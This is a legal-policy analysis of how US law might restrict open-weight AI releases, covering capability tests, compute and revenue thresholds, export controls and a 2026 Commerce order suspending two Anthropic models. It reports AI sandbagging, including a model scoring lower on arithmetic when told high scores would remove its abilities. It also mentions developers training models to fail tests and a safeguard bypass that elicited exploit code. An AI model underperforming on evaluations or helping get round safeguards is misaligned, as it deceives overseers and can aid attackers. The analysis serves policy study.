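As models improve, most eventually score near the maximum on any given test. The test then no longer separates dangerous models from ordinary ones, and a ban tied to it would cover nearly every new model. Benchmark designers respond with harder versions, which is why Mistral reports results on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0. Scores on different versions are not comparable, so a rule would have to name the version, and an agency would need the power to replace it. The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this problem by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke an assessor's licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete.

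A ban would also give developers a reason to want low test scores, when they normally want high ones. They could lower scores legitimately by removing dangerous material from the training data. They could also cheat by training the model to fail the test's particular questions while leaving the underlying ability intact. Keeping some questions secret would make this harder, and so would fine-tuning the model before the test, which may make it show the ability again.

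A model's answers may also change when the prompt shows that it is being tested. In 2024, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower on an arithmetic test when it was given documents stating that a high score would lead to the removal of some of its abilities. Examiners can disguise a test as ordinary work and compare the results with those of an undisguised test, but a low score is still weaker evidence than a high one, because a model can fail for many reasons but cannot break into a hardened network by accident.

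### Marginal risk as a legal test

A score also means little until the law says what to compare it with. A statute would have to choose among the baselines in NTIA's marginal-risk test, and the choice could determine whether a release is legal. Suppose a Chinese open model succeeds at 60% of the tasks in an attack test, and an American company wants to publish one that succeeds at 62%. The release would be illegal under a fixed limit of 50%. If the law instead used the Chinese model as the baseline, the added risk would be two percentage points, which may be less than the error in the test.

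The FRONTIER Act is unclear about whether another AI model's answers count as publicly available. The exclusion in its definition of catastrophic risk does not treat them as a public source. But the weapons part of the definition covers only "assistance that is not publicly available", without limiting the source, so a developer could argue that help from a model anyone can download is publicly available. A ban should settle this question in its text.

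Supporters of a strict ban can object that a marginal-risk test lets foreign companies weaken American law, since every dangerous model published in China makes the next American one look less harmful. Ten releases that each improve on the last by two points also add up to a 20-point gain, though none looks significant by itself. Congress could limit this by measuring every release against a baseline with a fixed date. The opposing argument is that forbidding an American company to publish what anyone can already download from China does little for safety. A ban would also be harder to defend in court if the government could not say what it prevented.

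### Training cost and developer revenue

Lawmakers have also used training cost to exempt small developers from these laws. The final version of SB 1047 applied only if a model's training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes the importance of requiring both conditions. An earlier version covered any model that was trained with more than 10^26 operations or was expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024, which would have covered efficient newcomers. The final version would have excluded more and more models as computing became cheaper, and only the legislature could have changed the dollar figure.

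A cost threshold leaves out efficient models. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the sparse model in the worked example costs about $9 million. A developer can also partly control the figure by choosing which experiments, salaries and failed runs to assign to a model. The FRONTIER Act avoids part of that problem by counting a company's total AI development spending over three years. That total includes security and evaluation, so spending on testing a model brings the company closer to the threshold.

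Revenue is easy to check but has little to do with how dangerous a published model is. SB 53 reserves its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. A release ban with that condition would cover Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Alibaba. It would leave out university groups, most start-ups and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit funded mainly by grants and donations. DeepSeek's status could depend on whether the law counts the revenue of affiliated companies, because its founder also controls the hedge fund it grew out of.

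The FRONTIER Act's combined tests would exclude an even more important kind of developer. To count as "large", a company needs more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A laboratory that raises $2 billion from investors, spends half of it on training and gives its models away might earn less than $50 million. It would escape a ban limited to large developers, even though its main activity would be publishing powerful weights. A revenue condition makes sense for duties that require a compliance department, such as annual audits, but it makes little sense for a ban on publishing weights, which a company can obey without one.

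### A line that moves with the best public model

Congress could tie the limit to the most capable model already available to download. Developers could publish anything up to that level, or slightly above it, and the limit would rise as more capable models were released. European law already defines "high-impact" capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Maldonado wants CAISI to write a definition for the United States that changes with the technology.

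A limit tied to the best public model bases the threshold on marginal risk. Published models stay published, so the limit can rise but not fall, and a developer whose model is legal in March can count on it being legal in June. If the law allows nothing above the best public model, though, American companies can only match whoever is ahead, which at present often means a Chinese developer. If it allows a margin, each release can exceed the previous best by that amount. The best model in biology may also not be the best in cyber, so the agency would need a separate limit for each hazard.

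A rule could define frontier models by how familiar they are to regulators rather than by how well they perform. American chemical law requires a manufacturer to notify the government before making a substance that is not on an official list. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests a similar distinction between known and unknown AI models, under which a model would leave the frontier category once regulators understood it. This definition suits a rule that delays publication while officials study a new model, but it fits a permanent ban poorly because the ban would stop covering a model that officials understood well, even if they had found it dangerous.

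### Clear enough to enforce

The Constitution's due process guarantee prevents the government from punishing people under a law too vague to follow. Courts ask whether an ordinary person could tell what the law forbids and whether it encourages arbitrary enforcement. They require more clarity from criminal laws and laws that affect speech than from ordinary economic regulation. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court added that a law can be made less vague by punishing only knowing violations or by letting businesses ask the government for clarification in advance.

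In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down a sentencing law that depended on whether a crime involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". That wording resembles Executive Order 14110's reference to tasks that pose "a serious risk to security". But the sentencing law made judges imagine the typical version of a crime and estimate its risk, and the Court said it did not doubt laws that apply a risk standard to what a person actually did. A ban that requires tests of an actual model is closer to those laws, though a prosecution based on the words "serious risk" alone would still invite a challenge.

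A numerical compute line is the safest choice on this point, though the statute still needs careful drafting. The FRONTIER Act numbers its definitions but refers to them by letter, so its definition of a developer cites a "subsection (l)" that does not exist. A court would probably correct the error, but a law with prison terms should not contain such mistakes. A named test with a fixed score can also be clear. Developers may not know during training how a model will score, but they can find out before they publish it, and publication is the act the ban would punish.

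The Sanders-Casar bill is more exposed to a vagueness challenge. According to Tom's Guide, it would permanently ban systems that could outperform people at most intellectual tasks, or that could plan and carry out actions able to destroy humanity. People could disagree for years about whether a system meets the first description, and no existing test can establish whether it meets the second. The bill's recklessness requirement reduces the problem somewhat, as would rules from the department it proposes to create, but a developer facing up to 20 years in prison would still have a serious argument that the text was unclear about which systems it banned.

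### Compute first, tests second

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) accepts that compute is an imprecise measure of risk and recommends using it to select models for further scrutiny. Under a release ban designed this way, a developer could freely publish a model below the compute threshold. Above the threshold, the developer would have to submit the model for testing before release, and the results would determine whether it could publish the weights. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism is weaker against this rule, because exceeding the threshold only triggers testing, but it still applies to dangerous models below the threshold, which would not be tested.

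The first threshold therefore has to be much lower than 10^26 operations. A threshold of 10^26 would leave models like DeepSeek-V4-Pro untested. Even 10^25 might miss them, since a model with 49 billion active parameters reaches it only after training on about 34 trillion tokens. A threshold of 10^24 would cover them comfortably, but it would also cover a dense 12-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which can run on a good laptop. The agency would need a cheap automated screen for most submissions and would reserve the slow, expensive trials for models that come near the limit.

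The law needs a separate trigger for distilled and fine-tuned models. It could require testing for any model that a developer knowingly derives from one above the threshold, however little compute the new model uses. It could also let the agency require testing of a smaller model when it has specific evidence of danger, much as the European Commission can designate models below its own threshold. In fairness to developers, the agency should have to act before the model is published, and nobody should be penalized for releasing a model that was legal at the time.

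Congress would have to give the agency these powers expressly. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that an agency with authority only to update a compute figure might be unable to consider other factors when the technology changes. The statute should therefore name the hazards and the level of harm that justifies a ban. It should also direct the agency to choose and publish the tests and scores, and to revise them in either direction.

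Of these designs, the two-stage rule is the most likely to cover dangerous models without leaving small developers unsure of the law. But if the agency's second-stage tests are weak, the rule will delay harmless models and let some dangerous ones through, as a plain compute threshold would, but at greater expense.

| Threshold | Certainty for developers | Resistance to evasion | Cost of testing | Risk of being struck down as vague |
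|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute line | High; developers can estimate compute before training | Low; misses sparse, distilled and newer, more efficient models | Very low | Low |
| Capability test | Low before training, better before release | Moderate; covers small models, but developers may train for low scores | High, especially in biology | Low with a named test and score, high with a general description |
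| Training cost | Moderate; depends on prices and accounting | Low; costs fall and companies can reassign expenses | Very low | Low |
| Developer revenue | High for most companies, lower near the limit | Low; start-ups and non-profits can publish equally capable models | None | Low |
| Best model already public | Moderate; the limit only rises, but comparisons are disputable | Low to moderate; small steps add up | High | Moderate |
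| Compute line, then tests | High below the line, moderate above it | Moderate to high if it covers derived models | Moderate with a cheap first screen | Low if the agency publishes the tests and scores |

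## How a release ban differs from an export control, and what a Commerce rule could do

The Commerce Department can already require a licence before an American company sends sensitive technology abroad. Someone who wants to stop open-weight releases without waiting for Congress is likely to try that power first, but Congress wrote it for a different purpose. An export control restricts sending an item out of the country or giving it to a foreign person. A release ban would forbid publishing weights to anyone, including people in the United States, but would not restrict private sales to foreign buyers.

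Licensing would also work differently under a release ban than under an export control. An exporter applies to send a particular item to a named recipient for a stated use, so officials can approve some recipients and refuse others. A developer that posts a model for public download does not know who will take a copy, so a licence to publish would have to approve every recipient at once.

For most developers, an export control that covered published weights would work as a ban on ordinary posting. A typical download page does not check who its visitors are, so weights posted for Americans are available worldwide. Blocking foreign internet addresses would help little, because users can route their traffic through an American server. It would also miss foreigners inside the United States, and export law treats some disclosures to them as exports. To satisfy a strict export control, a developer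 would have to verify each downloader's identity and immigration status. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* objects that such checks would destroy the core of open access.

The table compares the rules in force in December 2026 with a stricter export control and with a release ban that covers only public posting.

| Case | Export rules in December 2026 | Export control that covers published weights | Release ban |
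|---|---|---|---|
| Selling weights to a company in the United States | No licence, unless the seller knows of an unlawful onward export | Same | Allowed |
| Selling weights to a customer abroad | Usually no licence; needed for embargoed countries, restricted buyers and some military or weapons uses | Licence, perhaps with an exemption for allies | Allowed |
| Giving weights to a foreign employee in the United States | Usually no licence | Licence if weights are "technology", unless the employee is a permanent resident or refugee | Allowed |
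| Posting weights online for anyone | No licence; published weights are outside the rules | Licence, unless the developer can keep foreigners out | Forbidden |
| Downloading a Chinese open model | No licence, because it is an import | Same, but reposting the model could need a licence | Allowed, unless the ban also covers acquiring weights |

An export control would burden a laboratory that employs foreign researchers, even if the laboratory never publishes anything. The control would do little about an American who misuses an American model, as Just Security also points out.

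Controlling imports would take another kind of rule. Just Security describes a bill from Senator Hawley, separate from his testing bill, that would ban importing AI models, including open ones, from China or exporting them there. Without such a law, Americans may download Chinese weights, though National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* warns that a company can still violate export rules by how it uses a Chinese model. For example, an engineer who pastes controlled design data into a chatbot hosted in China may have exported the data, whereas running a downloaded copy of the model in the United States avoids that transfer.

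### From item to licence

Commerce's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act authorises the President to regulate exports of technologies and other items, along with certain high-risk activities of Americans, and directs him to act mainly through Commerce, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

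A company that wants to send model weights abroad first has to determine whether the EAR apply. They cover nearly all goods, software and technology in the United States, and American-made items anywhere. Section 734.3(b)(3) excludes published software and information, and section 734.7 defines "published". If the weights qualify, BIS cannot restrict where they are sent.

Otherwise, the company looks for the weights on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Model weights used to have their own entry, 4E091, in which the 4 stood for computers and the E for technology. Software entries have a D instead of an E. Items without an entry fall into a residual class called EAR99. BIS deleted 4E091 in November 2026, so most unpublished weights are probably now EAR99, although those of a model specialised in designing missile parts might fit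 another entry.

An item's entry lists the reasons it is controlled, and a country chart shows which destinations require a licence for those reasons. EAR99 items need no licence for most countries. Regardless of the item's class, further rules apply to particular users and uses, such as work on chemical weapons. BIS can also tell a single company that a transaction now needs a licence, as it told Anthropic in June 2026. If a licence is required, the company checks whether a published exception covers the shipment before applying.

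Suppose a company in Seattle plans to send the weights of an unpublished model to a hospital in Munich. The EAR apply because the weights are in the United States, but the company needs no licence because the weights are not on the control list, the hospital is not a restricted buyer and the use is medical. If the buyer were a Chinese institute on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign parties, the company would need a licence. But the company could instead post the weights publicly, and the institute could download them, without anyone violating the EAR.

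A willful violation of ECRA carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. For other violations, BIS can impose a civil penalty of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can also bar the offender from exporting. The time limit for bringing a case is five years, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Because a free model has no sale price, the maximum civil penalty could be trivial for a large company unless the government counted each download as a violation.

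### Software or technology

The EAR define software as programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute. A weights file contains numbers, not instructions, and the code that runs the model is in a separate file. Weights better fit the definition of technology, which is information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. BIS classified them as technology when it created 4E091, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June letter, calls access to weights "probably a technology release".

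The classification is still open to dispute. Technology has to be necessary for some item, and it is unclear what that item is when the weights are themselves the product. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the June letter never identified one. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown notes that this wording dates from 1996 or earlier and cannot have referred to modern AI. BIS could settle the dispute by adding weights to the definition, as far as the similar definition in ECRA allows.

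Whether model weights count as technology or object code matters most for foreign staff. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country, but object code, the machine-readable form of a program, is exempt. A laboratory may therefore need a licence before a Chinese engineer in California can handle a controlled model if weights are technology, but may not if they are more like object code. The classification makes no difference to a public release, because the exclusion for published material covers both software and technology.

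### What counts as published

Under section 734.7, technology or software is published when it "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section lists several ways to publish, including through libraries, at open conferences and on websites that anyone can visit. A normal open-weight release meets this definition.

A cautious release might not qualify for the exclusion from the EAR. If a developer gives weights only to approved researchers and forbids them to share the files, it has restricted further dissemination, so the weights stay under the EAR. The exclusion therefore favours a developer that posts a model for everyone over one that shares it with 200 vetted laboratories. Licence terms that restrict only how people use a model, such as a ban on military work, probably do not affect its status, because the test is whether recipients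 may pass the weights on.

One could also argue that the phrase "has been made available" exempts only copies shared after publication. On that reading, weights on a developer's private server are unpublished until the upload finishes, so the upload itself exports an item still subject to the EAR. If those weights required a licence, the developer would need it before publishing them.

The better reading is that the exclusion protects the first posting too. Section 734.7 counts posting on a public website as publishing, and it would be odd if the act that removes information from the controls were itself unlawful. The section also covers unpublished manuscripts that researchers send to journal editors. For years, BIS told scientists in guidance printed with the regulations that they needed no licence to send a paper to a foreign journal, because the EAR did not cover technology that the transaction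 itself would make public. BIS could still argue otherwise from the wording in a case about weights, and it can change its own regulation.

### How BIS has narrowed the exclusion before

Export controls have covered published software before. In 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption products from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce list and directed that published encryption software remain under export control. Source code printed in a book was exempt, but the same code on a disk or a website was not.

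The EAR define the export of such software to include making it available for transfer abroad over the internet, unless the person posting it takes adequate precautions, which include checking the network address of each computer that requests the file. Posting the software online in the United States without these precautions is therefore an export, and BIS does not have to prove that anyone in another country downloaded it.

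The encryption controls later became much weaker. From 2000, programmers could publish encryption source code if they emailed the government its web address, and since 2021 only code with non-standard cryptography has required the email. The precedent shows that BIS can keep published software under the EAR and require notice before release, but the remaining rules for published code are far from a ban. Programmers challenged the original rules in court as restrictions on speech.

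Clinton's order justified the controls by the encryption software's "functional capacity", meaning what it could do when run, and said the software should not be treated as technology. BIS could make the same functional argument about weights, which are useful mainly because a computer can run them. But calling weights "technology" would weaken that argument, because the EAR define technology as information, and a developer making a speech claim would quote that definition against the government.

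A narrower exception for gun files is closer to what a rule on open weights would need. Since 2020, the EAR have covered files posted online if a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use them directly to make a firearm or its frame or receiver, even though the files are public. The exception does not cover general writing about gunsmithing. A similar exception for AI could cover weights that are ready to run but leave out research papers and training code. However, BIS can test a gun file by checking whether the machine will make the part, while testing a model for dangerous abilities takes far longer.

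### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS has written one rule that explicitly controlled AI weights, the AI Diffusion Rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). It issued the rule in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of the rule concerned chips, but its new entry 4E091 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies from a short list of allied countries could use an exception. A companion rule covered certain weights produced abroad with American technology.

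The entry did not apply to weights that were "published" under section 734.7. BIS explained that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish without a licence outweighed the risks at the time. The entry also excluded lightly modified versions of published models, up to a limit on additional training. It exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, because BIS reasoned that an adversary would not bother to steal a weaker model when it could download a stronger one. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models as open models improved.

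By saying "currently", BIS suggested that it could require a licence for publication if the balance changed. The rule records BIS's policy judgment about open weights in 2025, but it is weak evidence that ECRA would support a control on publishing them, because BIS didn't impose one and so nobody had reason to challenge it in court.

The rule's legal status was confusing for most of its existence. It took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to comply until May 15. On May 13, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule and told staff not to enforce it. Many people took this as a repeal. In June 2026, for instance, the Harvard Law Review essay still described the rule as rescinded.

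The text had remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO examined the announcement at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request and concluded in May 2026 that BIS had started but not finished rescinding the rule. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), in Chemical Facility Security News, reports that BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. Pillsbury advised companies to keep assessing their exports against the old rule in case the government later changed its mind.

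On November 19, 2026, BIS formally removed 4E091, the export control entry for AI model weights, along with the provision on foreign-produced weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Both deletions were part of a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The entry had been in American export law for 22 months, but BIS never enforced it. A new control on weights would now need a new entry.

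### How BIS could write a rule on open weights

BIS would first have to add a paragraph to section 734.7 keeping the published weights of covered models subject to the EAR, as it did for gun files. Without that paragraph, published weights would remain outside the EAR even if BIS added a list entry for them. BIS should also define posting weights on a site open to foreigners as an export, as it did for encryption. The list entry would then specify which models are covered, and the licensing policy would set out when BIS would approve a release.

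BIS's licensing policy would determine how close the rule came to a ban. BIS could refuse every application for models above a threshold, or it could grant a licence to any developer whose model passed tests for dangerous abilities, which would turn the export rule into a pre-release review. Either version would need an exception for private sharing with vetted foreign researchers and employees to avoid restricting far more than publication.

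BIS could issue the entry quickly through 0Y521, a temporary class for items that warrant control but have no entry yet. Items normally stay in the class for one year, which can be extended, and then move to a permanent entry or lose their special control. In January 2020, BIS used the class for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images, and required a licence to export it to any country except Canada. Mayer Brown suggests using the class to set common technical limits for AI models. The class alone would not cover open weights, because BIS can put an item in a class only if the item is already subject to the EAR.

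Section 4817 of title 50, part of ECRA, has a separate procedure for emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce works with other departments to identify them and must invite public comment. The departments must consider whether other countries are developing the technology and whether a control would stop it from spreading. These questions are difficult for open weights while Chinese developers publish models a few months behind the best closed ones. Once the departments identify a technology, Commerce can control it by regulation or through interim measures, including notices to individual companies.

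Controls under Section 4817 also cannot cover anything protected by the exemption for informational materials in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the President's main sanctions statute. That exemption covers publications in any format. Whether it covers model weights is an open question, but a developer would certainly raise it. BIS could avoid the dispute by relying on its general power to maintain the Control List, which has no such restriction.

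Commerce would also have to choose how much notice to give. With a proposed rule, an agency publishes a draft, considers comments and then issues a final version, often many months later. An interim final rule takes effect at once, and the agency takes comments afterwards. BIS used an interim final rule for the AI Diffusion Rule and for its November 2026 chip rule, which took effect three days after it became available for public inspection. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives January 19, 2027, as the comment deadline for the chip rule.

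If BIS proposed a rule on open weights, developers would know for months that a restriction was coming, and some would publish their models before it took effect. An interim rule would prevent this, but BIS would write it without hearing from the people who share and modify weights and know those practices best. BIS could instead consult on the general design while an interim control applied to the few models closest to the threshold for restriction.

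ECRA allows this speed because it exempts the department's export-control work from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law that governs how federal agencies make rules. The department does not have to seek comments before a rule takes effect. Its rules are also exempt from the APA's judicial review provisions, which let courts strike down regulations that are arbitrary or exceed an agency's power.

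The Congressional Review Act would still require BIS to send the rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress could reject it through a fast procedure. ECRA does not exempt BIS from the Act, and GAO applied the Act even to BIS's May 2025 announcement that it would stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. The President can veto a rejection, but if the rejection stands, the agency may not issue another rule in substantially the same form. ECRA separately requires advance notice to two congressional committees when the regulations change.

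Other parts of the executive branch may have more influence than Congress at this stage. In announcing the November chip rule, BIS described it as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads this as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about issuing the rule.

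### Whether ECRA reaches release inside the United States

ECRA lets the President control exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers". The statute defines an in-country transfer as a change of user or use within a single foreign country, so the term does not cover transfers within the United States. The definition of "export" includes sending an item abroad and releasing technology to a foreign person in the United States, but it does not mention giving technology to an American there.

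The statute also covers Americans' activities related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and foreign military and intelligence services. BIS can use this power against someone who helps a foreign army adapt a model, even if the model is public. The power is much harder to apply to publishing a general-purpose model, because the developer is not supporting any particular weapon or foreign service.

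BIS could therefore defend a rule that required a licence to post weights where foreigners can download them, which would cover most open-weight releases. BIS would have much less basis for forbidding a release limited to US citizens and permanent residents. A developer could verify every downloader's status and distribute weights to a million such people without exporting anything. One of them would probably repost the file and become the exporter, but the original developer would have a good defence if its checks were adequate.

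BIS could try to block this route by arguing that a million domestic copies make export inevitable. The prediction is sensible, but it is a weak basis for applying an export statute to domestic releases, because the same reasoning would let the government require a license for domestic sales of almost any portable technology. The rule would also be harder to defend as an export control if officials justified it by the danger that Americans would attack targets in America, since that is a domestic safety concern.

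A challenger would invoke the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could use an old statute to decide a matter of great economic and political importance. Control over who may publish AI models would probably qualify. Congress has also considered giving BIS more explicit powers but has not done so. In 2024, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the ENFORCE Act, a bill on exports of AI systems, but it did not become law. BIS had supported another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority over cloud access to chips, but then issued its November 2026 rule without that new authority, as WilmerHale points out.

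The government would reply that export controls concern national security, where Congress usually gives the President wide discretion. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in 2025 that the major questions doctrine does not belong in that field, but the Court has not adopted a general exception. The government's reply is stronger for a rule requiring a licence to post weights where anyone in the world can access them, which resembles the encryption controls, than for a rule on domestic distribution. Courts also give failed bills limited weight, since Congress may reject a bill for reasons unrelated to an agency's existing powers.

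*Loper Bright* also weakens Commerce's authority to interpret "export". ECRA clearly lets Commerce decide which items to put on its list, and a court would respect that choice. But whether giving weights to an American is an export is a question of law, and BIS's answer would no longer get special deference. The government could argue that *Loper Bright* does not apply, because the decision rested on the APA's instruction that courts decide questions of law, and ECRA exempts export controls from that part of the APA. A judge would probably interpret the statute independently anyway, since the Court described this as the traditional job of judges.

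The APA exemption matters more for getting into court. Without the usual right to sue, a developer that challenged the rule on statutory grounds before it was enforced would have to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court stressed that such claims rarely succeed and reserved them for cases such as an agency's violation of a specific statutory prohibition. Developers could still bring constitutional claims, or contest BIS's authority as a defence if it tried to punish them. But few companies would publish a model and risk prosecution to find out whether the rule was valid, so a rule that a court might eventually overturn could stop releases for years.

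### Where export controls can still work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but "only at the right chokepoints". The most obvious chokepoints come before publication. With a control like 4E091, BIS can require a licence to transfer closed weights to a foreign partner or a data centre abroad, without changing the exclusion for published material. A foreign company that never received the weights could not leak them.

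Commerce can also control exports of the advanced chips needed in large numbers to train a successor to a published model or serve a very large model to millions of users. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the exporter knows the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of BIS's performance measure, equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule may slow a Chinese laboratory that wants to build on an American open model, but it will not affect someone who runs a smaller model on a single machine.

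BIS can also restrict expert help. A published model may fall outside the EAR even when the EAR covers unpublished code or engineering advice for adapting it to a foreign military's needs. These controls work because the government can identify a supplier and a recipient, which it cannot do for an anonymous download. They are poorly suited to preventing a small group from using an open model to make a weapon, since such a group might need neither advanced chips nor an American adviser.

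China has proposed its own export restrictions on advanced AI technologies, which Shivam describes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. The draft's technical criteria include 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters and a place among the top ten models on relevant leaderboards. DeepSeek-V4-Pro might fall below both numerical thresholds and still be covered because of its ranking. The draft would not restrict ordinary online access, but its effect on downloadable weights is uncertain. If Beijing did restrict them, BIS would have a better answer to the objection that foreigners can download a Chinese model instead.

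## An order to a single developer

Commerce can also restrict a model without writing a rule, by sending the developer an is-informed letter, a notice that the company now needs a licence for a stated item or transaction. On June 12, 2026, it sent one to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and by that night no customer could use the company's two newest models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model. The weights stayed on Anthropic's servers, so the case did not test a release ban. But officials who wanted to stop an open-weight release at short notice would probably use the same kind of letter.

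### How the letters work

Several sections of the EAR allow these letters, each for a particular danger. The one Commerce cited to Anthropic, section 744.22(b), concerns foreign military intelligence. It allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. BIS's text of the section, as it read in 2024, does not require the agency to describe its evidence, hear from the company first or set an end date. Officials review any licence application with a presumption of denial.

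That text also does not specify who must sign. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2022 edition of a neighbouring rule, section 744.9, officials could give notice orally if a Deputy Assistant Secretary signed a written version within two working days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the Anthropic letter.

BIS can give notice in the Federal Register or by private letter to a single company. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment, because ECRA exempts export controls from the usual rulemaking procedure.

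Before 2026, BIS mostly used these letters to stop American companies from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains. BIS does not publish the letters, though they often precede a public rule. The earlier letters typically named a product and a few buyers, while the one sent to Anthropic covered every foreign person.

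### The shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

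The two sides disagree about what happened after the government learned of this. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

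The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), it required a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The letter covered foreign users inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including the Americans whose access the letter did not restrict.

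Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.7, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. If Anthropic's tests are right, the government's order denied foreigners little that they could not already get elsewhere. The government's better argument is that a bypass that exposes minor flaws today may lead to one that exposes the underlying model's full abilities.

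### The terms of the return

On June 26, Lutnick partly relaxed the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that a second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees. The letter also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), and Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time. Fable 5, the version meant for the public, stayed offline.

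A third letter, on June 30, withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick wrote in the letter that Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which the company says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupted harmless coding work more often.

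In its own announcement, Anthropic went beyond the three commitments. It promised to give designated officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so they could test both the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also promised to tell the government about serious bypasses, supply computing power for joint research and help write a voluntary industry standard.

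Spencer Fane points out that the exact terms remain undisclosed. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but gave no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic had reason to settle quickly. It had recently filed for a stock-market listing, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observed that a standing threat to switch off its models could have hurt the share sale.

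### The two legal grounds

The letter relied first on 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the ECRA provision that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before. The statute gives other departments and the public a say in identifying such technologies, but Anthropic's models had been public for only three days. Commerce could argue that interim controls exist for this kind of emergency, but that reading would let it skip the identification process whenever it wanted to act quickly.

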